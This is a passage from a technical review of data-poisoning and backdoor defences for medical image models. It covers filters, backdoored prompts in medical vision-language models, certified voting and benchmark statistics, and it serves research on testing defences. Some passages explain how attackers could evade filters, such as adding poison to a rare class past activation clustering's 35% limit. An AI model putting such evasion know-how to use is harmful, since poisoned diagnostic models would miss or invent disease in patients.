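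MADS ignores clean accuracy, which is a serious flaw. If a defence damages every model so badly that none ever gives the attacker's answer, the attack success rate is 0% on every dataset and MADS is zero, the best possible score. A defence that does nothing can also score zero if the attack succeeds equally often on every dataset.

This problem occurs in practice. Three defences scored close to zero. Two of them, I-BAU and Trap and Replace, left ImageNet models with average accuracies of roughly 2% and 14%, respectively. The third, PDB, failed completely on ImageNet, so at most two datasets can have contributed to its score. Abad and colleagues point out these failures.

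A benchmark would be more useful to a buyer if it reported, for each defence, the highest attack success rate and the largest loss of clean accuracy on any dataset, along with the number of failed runs.

### Should testers tune the defences?

Most defences have settings that someone must choose, such as how many cases to discard. Abad and colleagues used the default settings from each defence's published code, which they consider the only fair and realistic option. Tuning takes computing time, and researchers may put more effort into tuning their own method than its rivals. A hospital also can't tune a defence against an attack it doesn't know about, so testers who adjust the settings until a known attack fails are using information a hospital wouldn't have.

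Developers usually choose a defence's default settings on a particular dataset, so a test on another dataset partly measures how well those settings carry over. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimated several defences. Metasift may be one of them. It selects 1,000 images by default, according to Han and colleagues. A model trained on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images would see ten per class, so an accuracy of 12% would not be surprising. Abad and colleagues do not say whether the small selection caused the low accuracy.

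If a defence's default settings make a model obviously inaccurate on ordinary patients, no hospital would put that model into use. Someone would change the settings or drop the defence. The default result is therefore a poor estimate of what the method can do, although it is a fair estimate of what happens when a user installs the software and does nothing else.

Testers could settle much of the disagreement by considering what a hospital can measure. A hospital can measure sensitivity and specificity on its own verified cases, so a benchmark can reasonably let defenders tune every defence using those measurements, with the same number of attempts for each. Because a hospital can't measure the success of an unknown attack, defenders should not use the final test's attack for tuning, though testers could let them practise on a different one. Reporting both default and tuned results would show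 how much a defence depends on expert adjustment.

### Two clinical tests

Tamang tested two filters on PneumoniaMNIST, the set of tiny chest X-rays described earlier, and on CIFAR-10. Both filters use the model's internal representation of each training image. The first, spectral signatures, finds the direction in which the images of a class vary most and gives high scores to images far from the average in that direction. The second, activation clustering, splits each class into two clusters and flags the smaller one if it makes up no more than 35% of the class. It needs this limit because it always produces two clusters, even in a clean class.

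On the X-rays, clustering found at least 99.5% of the poisoned images on average at every poison rate, and raised no false alarms on clean data in five training runs. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned, it flagged nothing in any of the five runs, although the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. Spectral signatures did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.545. Tamang combined the two methods into a single score, but this score failed when both methods failed.

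The 35% limit probably explains why clustering failed. The poisoned share of the attacker's chosen class is

p / (q + p)

where p is the poison rate and q is that class's original share of the data. In CIFAR-10, each class has 10% of the images, so a poison rate of 10% makes half of the chosen class poisoned. In the X-ray data, the chosen class was "normal", with 25.8% of the images, and the poisoned share was only 28%. Tamang cautions that the clusters themselves were not checked in the failed runs, and that the limit can't explain why spectral signatures failed too.

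If this explanation is right, the filter is weakest when the attacker's chosen class is rare. For a condition with 1% prevalence, a poison rate of about 0.54% is enough to reach the 35% limit. An attacker could then make healthy patients appear to have the condition without the filter flagging anything. An attack that hides the condition puts its poison in the large "healthy" class, where it remains a small minority.

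The false alarms also occurred on CIFAR-10. In two of five runs on clean data, clustering flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images, or 3.5% and 3.0%. It flagged none in the other three, and Tamang has no explanation for the difference. Five runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, since two out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 85%. Clustering raised no false alarms on the X-rays, which is encouraging, but that result comes from five runs on one small dataset.

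Tamang's study also includes an example of a filter that works less well than its AUROC suggests. In one run, 235 of 4,708 X-rays were poisoned, and spectral signatures had an AUROC of 0.941. But only 31% of the 235 highest-scoring images were poisoned. A hospital that discarded those 235 would have lost 162 genuine X-rays and kept 162 poisoned ones.

*BAPLe++* tests how well a finished system can be repaired. It uses four medical foundation models that compare an image with a written description of each possible finding. Developers can adapt such a model by training only a prompt, a short series of numbers placed before each description, and leaving the model itself unchanged. The attack hides a backdoor in the prompt. The proposed defence, DePLe, trains a new prompt on a small set of clean images while pushing it away from the suspect one.

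The study compares DePLe with four ways of altering an image before it reaches the model. The table shows two of these, JPEG compression and pixel deflection. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then the attack success rate, both in percent.

| Model and dataset | No defence | JPEG compression | Pixel deflection | DePLe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MedCLIP, COVID X-rays | 81 / 100 | 80 / 55 | 66 / 64 | 83 / 5 |
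| MedCLIP, RSNA18 X-rays | 61 / 100 | 59 / 46 | 34 / 32 | 68 / 33 |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID X-rays | 84 / 100 | 74 / 88 | 49 / 57 | 83 / 54 |
| PLIP, Kather tissue images | 88 / 98 | 85 / 56 | 26 / 43 | 94 / 21 |
| QuiltNet, DigestPath tissue images | 90 / 82 | 92 / 60 | 49 / 99 | 91 / 66 |

DePLe usually did best, but the attack often still worked. In the first row, DePLe nearly stopped the attack. In the last row, two in three attacks succeeded despite it, and plain JPEG compression did slightly better. Pixel deflection made that attack more successful and almost halved clean accuracy.

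It is also hard to know how much of the attack success that remains after a defence comes from the backdoor, because *BAPLe++* omits the attack success rate for clean prompts as undefined. Testers could measure this rate by showing X-rays with the trigger to a model with a clean prompt. MedCLIP with a clean prompt classified only 60% of the RSNA18 X-rays correctly, so the 33% attack success rate that remains after DePLe could come mostly from the backdoor or mostly from ordinary error.

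The study found that images with the trigger did not form a single cluster in the model's representation. A filter that looks only for clusters of images, such as the one Tamang tested, might therefore miss this attack.

### Do filters discard rare patients?

A filter flags training cases that differ from the rest. Poisoned cases often differ, but so do genuine cases of a rare disease or an unusual form of a common one. If the filter removes the genuine cases, the model may later fail on similar patients, which is the kind of harm the defence was meant to prevent.

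Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, tested this with EPIC, which removes training images that affect the model differently from the others. One test used CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, and the task was to recognise blond hair. Blond men were the rarest group. For each group, the researchers measured the elimination factor:

elimination factor = (training examples removed from the group) / (training examples in the group)

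EPIC removed nearly all the poisoned images, but it generally removed genuine images from the rarest group at a similar rate. It removed far fewer images from the common groups.

To find out how much this mattered, the researchers ran EPIC in three ways: as designed, with a rule that protected the rare groups from removal, and with a rule that removed them as early as possible. The table gives the averages of three runs on CelebA.

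| | Rare groups protected | EPIC as designed | Rare groups removed early |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy in the worst group | 54.8% | 40.5% | 34.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 93.9% | 94.0% | 93.7% |
| Attack success rate | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

On CelebA, removing genuine images lowered the worst group's accuracy by 14 percentage points, more than four times the standard error, while overall accuracy barely changed. The removal added almost no protection, since the attack failed in all three versions. In a matching test on photographs of birds, the worst group's accuracy fell by 3.2 points, which is less than the standard error and could easily be due to chance.

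Other work suggests the same. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) proposes a filter based on how each example's error changes during training, and acknowledges that the filter may be more likely to flag examples from rare classes. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tests a privacy-protecting filter on coloured digits and finds that it removes minority examples more often than majority ones. The paper argues that this is partly unavoidable because models memorise unusual examples more than typical ones, and the filter has to remove what the model would memorise.

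Methods designed to help small groups can have the opposite problem of strengthening the poison. Just Train Twice trains a model, then trains again with more weight on the examples it got wrong the first time. On CelebA, it gave extra weight to 99.9% of the poisoned images, and the attack succeeded 97.7% of the time. When Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues prevented it from giving the poison extra weight, the success rate was 0.3%. Combining such a method with a filter did not solve either problem.

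Balancing the set of verified images across classes may reduce the losses. Han and colleagues' filter compares each image with a few that an expert has verified as clean. It wrongly removed about 180 to 220 images when the verified set covered every class equally, and about 1,500 to 2,200 when the researchers picked the set at random. A hospital could make sure its verified set includes rare conditions, although it would first have to find enough confirmed cases.

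None of these experiments on group losses used patient data, so the size of the problem in medicine is unknown. A clinical benchmark could measure it by running the filter on a clean archive and reporting the elimination factor for each condition and patient group. In the invented example used earlier, an attacker corrupted 100 images in an archive of 100,000 X-rays. A filter that discards 1% of that archive removes 1,000 images. If 120 of them show pneumonia in women under 40, that group loses 60% of its 200 pneumonia cases.

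The benchmark should then train a model on the remaining data and measure sensitivity for each group. It should also repeat the test with rare cases protected, as Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues did. A high elimination factor does little harm if the remaining cases are enough to learn from, and the comparison would show whether they are.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that stops every known attack may fail against one designed to get past it. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) tested filters based on several signs of unusual data, such as distance from the centre of a class. The filters stopped every existing attack tested, largely because the designers of those attacks had not considered defences. The researchers then designed three attacks with the filters in mind, and these evaded a broad range of filters at once.

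Tamang's results suggest that an attacker who knew little beyond the 35% limit could try to get past activation clustering by adding more poison to the chosen class. More poison would normally make an attack easier to detect, but a benchmark built on that assumption would test only small amounts and miss this failure.

Neither Tamang nor *BAPLe++* tests an adaptive attacker, and both list such tests as future work. Their results therefore apply only to attackers who don't know about the defence or don't respond to it. Such an attacker might be a careless insider, but not someone who has read the published code.

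Even in the 58% of papers that consider an adaptive attacker, readers can tell little from the word "adaptive" about how hard the attacker tried. A benchmark should state how many attempts the attacker gets and what the attacker knows, including the defence's settings and any verified cases the defence relies on. The attack should also work on an undefended model. If it succeeds 30% of the time without a defence and 25% with one, the adaptation may have made the attack weaker.

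### Guarantees from voting

A certified defence gives a mathematical guarantee that no attack below a certain size can change the model's answer for a particular patient, so there is no need to guess what an attacker will try. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) obtain this guarantee by combining the votes of separately trained models.

A fixed rule first assigns each training item to one of, say, 50 parts, based only on the item itself, so adding or removing other items never moves it to a different part. Developers then train one model on each part. For a new patient, all 50 models vote, and the most common answer becomes the final prediction. Adding or removing one training item changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote.

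Suppose 34 models vote for "pneumonia" and 16 for "no finding". Each corrupted model can take one vote from the winner and give it to the other side, which narrows the gap by two. The number of changes that the answer is certain to survive is

guaranteed changes = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes) / 2, rounded down

In this example, the guarantee covers up to (34 − 16) / 2 = 9 changes. Nine changes would tie the vote at 25 to 25, so the guarantee covers only eight if the tie-breaking rule favours "no finding".

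A guarantee against nine changes covers only four altered X-rays, because altering an image counts as removing the old version and adding a new one, and the two versions may belong to different parts of the training data. The same applies to flipped labels, unless the rule for dividing the data ignores the label. Levine and Feizi developed a version for label flipping that uses such a rule, so each flip affects only one model. Their version also lets every model learn from all the images, but only from the labels in its own part.

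Certified accuracy is the share of test cases that the vote gets right and that have a guarantee of at least a given size. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test images against nine added or removed training images, or against more than 300 flipped labels. On MNIST, they could do so against more than 500 added or removed images, or more than 600 flipped labels. The attacks on CIFAR-10 described earlier altered 500 images. A guarantee of nine covers only about four altered images, because each alteration counts as one removal and one addition. The defence may still withstand an attack that exceeds the guarantee, but there is no proof that it will.

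A guarantee means that the answer won't change, but the answer can still be wrong. If all 50 models classify every patient as healthy, each answer is guaranteed against 25 changes, including those for ill patients. For a rare disease, a benchmark should therefore report certified sensitivity, the share of ill patients whom the vote correctly flags with a guarantee of the stated size.

Voting also works least well for rare diseases. If an archive containing 200 cases of a disease is divided among 50 models, each model gets four cases on average. With a random division, about one model would get none, and three or four would get only one. Using fewer models gives each one more cases but weakens the guarantee.

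| Models | Average cases per model | Largest possible guarantee |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 20 | 5 changes |
| 50 | 4 | 25 changes |
| 200 | 1 | 100 changes |

The last column assumes that the vote is unanimous and that ties go to the original winner. Models trained on one case each are unlikely to all agree, so the guarantee against 100 changes would almost never apply.

Later methods improve this trade-off but don't remove it. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) divides the data into smaller parts and uses each part to train several models, which gives stronger guarantees. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that voting also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

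There may be a limit to how much such methods can improve. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a model needs at least n clean examples to make accurate predictions, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If a model needed at least 20 cases to learn a disease, an archive with 200 could tolerate roughly ten poisoned ones. The conjecture is unproven in general, but if it holds, voting is close to the best possible defence when it uses the most data-efficient way of training. A hospital could then get a stronger guarantee for a rare disease only by collecting more cases or using models that learn from fewer.

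The guarantee also depends on what counts as one item. If the rule assigns each image to a model separately, a hostile hospital that contributes 250 X-rays could influence all 50 models. If the rule assigns all of a hospital's images to the same model, that hospital controls only one vote. But a project with ten hospitals can then have at most ten models, and even a unanimous vote could withstand no more than five hostile hospitals.

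## Comparing results across clinical datasets

When two teams test different attacks on different datasets, their published figures may not show which attack does more damage. In an invented example, attack A raises the share of pneumonia cases that a model misses from 5% to 15% on one dataset, and attack B raises it from 30% to 42% on another. Attack B adds more percentage points (12 versus 10), but attack A increases the miss rate by a larger factor (3 versus 1.4).

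### Scales for the same damage

| Scale | Attack A | Attack B | Larger |
|---|---:|---:|:---:|
| Rise in miss rate | 10 points | 12 points | B |
| Miss rate after ÷ before | 3.0 | 1.4 | A |
| Odds of a miss after ÷ before | 3.4 | 1.7 | A |
| Share of previously detected patients now missed | 10.5% | 17.1% | B |
| Extra misses per 1,000 people tested, at a prevalence of 20% for A and 2% for B | 20 | 2.4 | A |

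The fourth row assumes that neither poisoned model finds anyone the clean model missed.

Ratios also depend on whether testers count misses or successes. Attack A lowers sensitivity from 95% to 85%, and attack B lowers it from 70% to 58%. A does more relative damage to the miss rate, which triples from 5% to 15%, while B raises it only from 30% to 42%. But B does more relative damage to sensitivity, because the model keeps 83% of its original sensitivity under B and 89% under A. The odds ratio avoids this problem because switching from misses to successes only inverts it. Any ratio is unreliable, however, when the clean model makes very few errors. If the clean model misses one of 200 ill patients instead of two, the ratio of miss rates doubles even though the poisoned model's miss rate is the same.

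A hospital usually needs the number of extra missed patients, which is the rise in points multiplied by prevalence and by the number of people tested. If a benchmark publishes both miss rates, the number of ill patients and the prevalence, readers can calculate every scale in the table. But no scale can separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the dataset. B's larger rise in points might come from a dataset on which any attack would do well. Testers can find out only by running both attacks on both datasets.

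### Prevalence and thresholds

As with enriched test sets, precision changes with prevalence even if the model stays the same. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates precision for a reader who is right about 90% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones. It is 8% at a prevalence of 1%, 50% at 10% and 90% at 50%. The table adds a hypothetical attack that lowers sensitivity from 90% to 70% and leaves specificity unchanged.

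| Prevalence | Precision before | Precision after | Fall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 8.3% | 6.6% | 1.7 points |
| 10% | 50.0% | 43.8% | 6.2 points |
| 50% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 2.5 points |

The attack makes the model miss the same share of ill patients at all three prevalences, but it looks most damaging at 10% if judged by the fall in precision.

AUPRC has the same problem because its baseline is the prevalence. An AUPRC of 0.30 is 30 times the baseline when prevalence is 1%, but worse than random guessing when prevalence is 50%. Two teams may also rank the same models differently because one uses AUROC and the other AUPRC. According to *Resolving power*, the two measures give the same ranking when one model's curve lies above the other's throughout, but can give different rankings when the curves cross.

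Results also depend on the measure that developers use to choose their final model. McDermott and colleagues simulated this choice with two groups, in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive. They repeatedly made small random changes to the model's scores and kept the best version. Choosing by overall AUPRC raised AUROC in the 5% group but lowered it in the 1% group, while choosing by overall AUROC raised it in both. A benchmark should therefore specify one selection measure for both clean and poisoned models.

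A threshold that works on one dataset can fail on another without any attack. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven types of network on each of four public X-ray collections and tested them on the other three, keeping the original thresholds. One network trained on CXR14 had an average AUROC of 0.66 on MIMIC, so it still ranked patients somewhat better than chance. But its sensitivity was 99.9% and its specificity 0.1%, which means it flagged almost everyone. (A passage in the paper's text swaps these two figures, but the results table and the general pattern support this reading.)

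An attack that hides disease could look harmless in an external test if the model flags every patient, because it then misses no cases. External tests like those by Kulkarni and colleagues therefore need a clean reference model on every dataset and a threshold that testers have checked on that dataset.

If an attacker has also poisoned the validation data, a threshold set on that data can cause much of the damage. In the mammography study by Stanley and colleagues, setting the threshold on wrong labels raised the share of dense Hologic images that the model missed from 10% to 48%. Only the threshold seems to have differed. If so, the model's scores were identical, and therefore its AUROC was too.

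The image counts explain the size of the jump. After the relabelling, about 19% of the images labelled "not dense" showed dense tissue. To stay within the 10% false-positive limit, the model had to leave about half of these unflagged, and it also missed about half of the other dense Hologic images. Anyone who publishes a miss rate should say which labels they used to set the threshold.

### Wrong answers in the test set

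Testers score a model against recorded labels, some of which are wrong. Suppose a two-class test has random label error e, meaning that each label has the same chance e of being wrong, whatever the patient's condition and the model's answer. A correct answer then counts as correct only if the label is right, and a wrong answer counts as correct if the label is wrong:

measured accuracy = (1 − e) × true accuracy + e × (1 − true accuracy)

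= e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy

Measured accuracy therefore changes by (1 − 2e) times the change in true accuracy. If e is 10% and an attack lowers true accuracy from 90% to 80%, measured accuracy falls from 82% to 74%, a drop of eight points instead of ten. If e is 25%, the same attack lowers measured accuracy by five points.

Sensitivity can suffer more. Take 1,000 patients, 100 of them with pneumonia, and give 10% of them the wrong label. Now 90 ill patients and 90 healthy ones carry the label "pneumonia". A model with a true sensitivity and specificity of 90% flags 81 of the first 90 and nine of the second, so its measured sensitivity is 50%. If an attack cuts true sensitivity to 70%, the measured figure is 40%, and a 20-point loss looks like ten. When specificity stays the same and label errors are unrelated to the model's errors,

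measured fall in sensitivity = true fall × share of positive labels that are correct

Radiologists have estimated that share for the main public collections. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019) reviewed 50 CXR14 images per label and accepted the label if it was at all plausible. Rafferty and Rajan had two radiologists review 20 images per label from MIMIC and 20 from CheXpert. The table shows how many labels each radiologist accepted.

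| Label | CXR14 | MIMIC | CheXpert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No finding | 76% | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 70% | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
| Fluid around the lung | 74% | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |

The samples are small, so 9 accepted labels out of 20 (45%) is compatible with a true share from 23% to 68%. Across six labels, the two radiologists accepted between 49% and 59% of the MIMIC and CheXpert labels, but these figures don't measure the accuracy of the full datasets because the researchers sampled equal numbers of common and rare findings.

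Many of the errors arose when software turned written reports into labels. The original report supported the radiologist rather than the label in 61 of 71 disputed cases in MIMIC and 64 of 70 in CheXpert. The software labeled one patient "pneumonia" because the report mentioned pneumonia in order to rule it out.

These errors also change what a poison count means. If 60% of the pneumonia labels in a dataset are correct, an attacker who flips 100 of them at random corrupts about 60 and corrects about 40. By the two radiologists' reading of CheXpert, flipping its pneumonia labels at random would correct more than it corrupted. Flipping 100 labels in each of two datasets may therefore add different amounts of poison, and the "clean" reference model was also trained on many wrong labels.

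### Images and reports give different answers

Even with better software, some disagreement between image labels and report labels would remain. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), radiologists labeled 650 X-rays without seeing the reports, and labeled the reports without seeing the X-rays. Of 794 findings marked as present on the images, 59% were negative in the report labels. Of 618 findings marked as present in the reports, 40% were negative in the image labels. The radiologists agreed closely on what the reports said, so misreading the reports was not the main cause. A doctor who writes a report usually knows the patient's history, but the radiologists labeling the images did not.

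The choice of reference labels changed which models looked best. Fytas and colleagues ranked a group of fine-tuned image-and-text models against both sets of labels for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order. For fluid around the lung, the correlation across all models was about 0.96. The study involved no poisoning, but a poisoning benchmark with labels from images could plausibly rank attacks differently from one with labels from reports.

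Elangovan and colleagues propose reporting results separately by how much the experts agree. They took 500 CheXpert images labelled by five radiologists and compared the labels of three other radiologists with the majority label. The three matched the majority about 95% of the time where the original five were nearly unanimous, and 63% of the time where the five had split three to two. Random guessing would match it half the time, so the split cases are of little use for telling a good reader from a bad one.

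An attack's damage should be easiest to measure on X-rays that radiologists agree about. But an attack meant to make a model miss faint pneumonia will mostly affect X-rays that radiologists disagree about. Leaving these out of a benchmark makes its labels more reliable, but the benchmark may then fail to detect the attack. It is better to report results both with and without them.

### Label errors that follow patient groups

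Random label errors shrink every difference between results by the same factor, so the ranking changes only by chance. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that only this uniform kind of error guarantees that the best model on the noisy labels is also the best on the correct ones. In one of its examples, where a different pattern of errors affected 42% of labels, the model that scored best on the noisy labels had a true accuracy 18% below the best available. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) likewise found that two image models can swap ranks as the share of mislabelled test images grows.

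In clinical data, the rate of label errors can vary by patient group. For *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), a radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC reports that software had labelled "no finding" and confirmed only 64.1% of the labels. Label accuracy differed significantly by age, but not by sex or ethnicity. The labels were least accurate for patients aged 80 and over and most accurate for those aged 18 to 40.

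A difference in label error between patient groups can reverse a comparison of how much an attack harms them. Suppose an attack lowers true accuracy by 10 points in young patients and 15 in old ones, and the label error is 5% in the young and 25% in the old. Measured accuracy falls by 9 points in the young and 7.5 in the old, so the attack appears to harm young patients more.

The result is even more misleading if the label errors are in the same direction as the attack. Suppose a test set contains 100 women under 40 with pneumonia, 40 of whom are wrongly labelled "no finding". A clean model that flags 90% of the women produces 36 apparent false alarms among those 40, while a poisoned model that flags only half produces 20. The poisoned model misses far more disease, yet its measured specificity is higher. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022)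 adds that label error is a particular concern when testers combine characteristics such as age, sex and race, because the resulting groups are often small.

Testers can reduce the problem by having radiologists re-read the test images, including enough images from each group. For example, *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) describes how a board of radiologists produced the RSNA labels by reassessing X-rays from the public collection behind CXR14 for signs of pneumonia.

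### Missing groups, small images and repeat patients

Datasets differ in which patients they include and what they record about them. In the subsets that Rafferty and Rajan used, patients under 40 made up 32% of CXR14, 19% of CheXpert and 6% of PadChest, a Spanish collection. The MIMIC X-ray files they used gave neither age nor sex, so other teams have to link the files to separate hospital records to get this information. Some conditions are almost absent. The PadChest subset had 48 cases of pneumothorax, and a tenth of the data went into the test set, so the test set had about five cases. With five cases, one extra miss raises the miss rate by 20 percentage points.

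Broad categories can hide harm to a group even when the dataset includes it. If a dataset records age only as "under 60" or "60 or over", and women under 40 are a quarter of the ill patients under 60, an 18-point rise in those women's miss rate raises the under-60 rate by only 4.5 points. Combining racial groups causes the same problem. Jones and Glocker compared white patients with everyone else, while Bissoto and colleagues kept the groups separate and found that their model detected an enlarged heart in 60% of affected Black patients, 48% of Asian patients and 43% of white patients. In a combined "non-white" group, damage to Black patients would be diluted.

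The images also differ between datasets. Rafferty and Rajan used only X-rays taken from back to front, while most of Bissoto and colleagues' X-rays were taken from front to back. Bissoto and colleagues' model had a sensitivity of 59% on back-to-front X-rays and 46% on front-to-back ones. Rafferty and Rajan also trained a network to identify which of the four collections an X-ray came from, and it was almost always right. If developers pool images from several hospitals, a model could therefore learn a separate rule for each hospital, and poisoned data from one might harm mainly that hospital's patients.

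Small benchmarks often shrink the images. Oakden-Rayner gives the original size of the CXR14 X-rays as about 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, while the public version is 1,024 by 1,024. Tamang used PneumoniaMNIST, whose images are 28 by 28. A three-by-three-pixel trigger covers 1.1% of a PneumoniaMNIST image but less than 0.001% of a public CXR14 image, so the same trigger is a very different attack on the two datasets. If an X-ray covers 40 centimetres of the body, each pixel in the 28-by-28 version covers 1.4 centimetres. A one-centimetre nodule is smaller than that, so no benchmark with images this small can test whether an attack hides one.

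Dividing a dataset by image instead of by patient causes problems when patients have several images, because the same patient can appear in both the training and test data. The 224,316 X-rays in *CheXpert* (2019) come from 65,240 people. According to Oakden-Rayner, 84% of images in CXR14 belong to patients with more than one, and some are daily X-rays from intensive care that hardly change. If developers randomly assign 80% of images to training and a patient has five, the chance that a given test image from that patient has at least one of the other four in the training data is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%.

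Having X-rays from the same patient in both the training and test sets can distort a poisoning test in either direction. If the attacker flips the label on one of the patient's training images, the model may memorise the wrong answer and repeat it on a near-identical test image, which exaggerates the harm to new patients. If another of the patient's training images keeps its correct label, the model may recognise the patient and resist an attack that would work on a new one. Keeping all of each patient's images in the same set prevents both problems. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) supplies a standard division of the MIMIC images, which at least gives different teams the same test set.

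### Paired training runs

Even two models trained on clean data can disagree about many patients. In a non-clinical example from *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), two text classifiers trained on the same clean data with different random seeds disagreed on 9.5% of decisions.

Pairing can remove some of this variation. Testers train a clean and a poisoned model with the same seed, so that both start from the same parameters and see the cases in the same order, then subtract one result from the other. They repeat this with new seeds. The standard deviation of the difference is

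√(s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the clean and poisoned results, and r is the correlation between them. If both standard deviations are 3 points, the difference has a standard deviation of 4.2 points when r is zero and 1.9 when r is 0.8. Sharing a seed does not guarantee a high correlation, since a few changed labels early in training can send the two models in different directions. Testers have to check whether the differences really vary less.

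In Tamang's X-ray results, clean accuracy was 11 points lower when 10% of the data was poisoned, but chance could explain the difference. The five runs varied widely, and treating them as unpaired gives a standard error of 7.4 points for that difference.

Variation between training runs is separate from the luck of which patients are in the test set. Testers can estimate the first by comparing seeds on the same patients. For the second, they can keep the models fixed and repeatedly draw new samples from the test patients, as Fytas and colleagues did 1,000 times. Roughly,

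standard error = √(s² / R + c²)

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences between runs, R is the number of pairs, and c is the standard error from the choice of patients. With s at 4 points, c at 2.5 and ten pairs, the standard error is 2.8 points. Forty pairs reduce it only to 2.6. Ten pairs and four times as many patients reduce it to 1.8. Training more models cannot make up for a small test set.

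### Averages that hide a failure

Researchers often summarise results across several datasets by ranking the methods on each one and averaging the ranks. The table gives invented figures for the share of ill patients that poisoned models miss with each of three defences.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Average rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Defence X | 9% | 10% | 9% | 70% | 1.50 |
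| Defence Y | 10% | 11% | 10% | 12% | 1.75 |
| Defence Z | 13% | 14% | 13% | 15% | 2.75 |

Ranks don't reflect the size of the differences between defences. Defence X has the best average rank, although the model misses 70% of ill patients on the fourth dataset. X beats Y by only one point on each of three datasets, and its 58-point failure on the fourth lowers it by only two places.

Averages can also hide failures in individual settings. Tamang's clustering filter found an average of 81% of the poisoned images across six settings, but it found none in one of them. A high rank correlation can similarly hide disagreement within a group of models. For atelectasis, Fytas and colleagues found a correlation of at least 0.80 between the rankings of all models on image and report labels, even though the order within one group that included several of the best models was close to random. Weak models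 that rank at the bottom on both sets of labels can keep the overall correlation high.

A benchmark should report the result for every dataset and identify the worst result. If it also gives an average, it should state whether each dataset or each patient counts equally, because when patients count equally, a large dataset can hide a successful attack on a small one.

### A protocol for one chest X-ray comparison

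Suppose researchers want to know whether an attacker who flips 100 pneumonia labels does more damage by targeting women under 40 than by spreading the flips across all patients. They run both attacks on each of two hospitals' archives.

| | Choice |
|---|---|
| Fixed | One network design, image size, X-ray view and training procedure; one X-ray per patient; 20,000 training images per hospital, with 2,000 pneumonia cases, 200 of them in women under 40; the same age groups at both hospitals |
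| Fixed | Test set per hospital: 300 women under 40 with pneumonia, 300 other patients with pneumonia and 1,000 healthy patients, including healthy women under 40; three radiologists label each image without seeing the report |
| Fixed | Threshold that gives the clean model 90% specificity on verified validation images; the poisoned model with the same seed keeps it |
| Varied | Hospital; no attack, aimed flips or scattered flips; 25, 50 or 100 flips; ten seeds, shared between clean and poisoned models |
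| Reported | Miss rate and false alarm rate by group, for clean and poisoned models; added misses with 95% intervals; AUROC; poison count and share of the group's cases; results for every seed; results on test images where the radiologists disagreed |

Radiologists confirm each pneumonia label before the researchers flip it, so every flip introduces an error. The researchers train one clean model and six poisoned ones for each hospital and seed, for a total of 140 training runs. They also reset the threshold using validation labels with the same kind of flips, which requires no additional training, and report those results separately.

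Before they start, they decide to call the aimed attack more damaging only if it adds significantly more misses among women under 40 at both hospitals. The invented results for 100 flips might look like this:

| Women under 40 with pneumonia whom the model misses | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean model | 10% | 25% |
| Scattered flips | 11% | 26% |
| Aimed flips | 28% | 40% |
| Added by aimed flips (95% interval) | 18 points (12 to 24) | 15 points (9 to 21) |

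The aimed attack adds 17 points more than the scattered one at the first hospital and 14 more at the second. If the intervals for those two differences also exclude zero, the researchers can conclude that aiming the flips does more damage to young women than scattering them.

These results do not show that the first hospital is more vulnerable. The targeted attack raised the miss rate there by three percentage points more than at the second hospital, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −5.5 to 11.5. The miss rate grew 2.8-fold at the first hospital and 1.6-fold at the second, but these ratios differ mainly because the first hospital's model missed fewer patients when trained on clean data.
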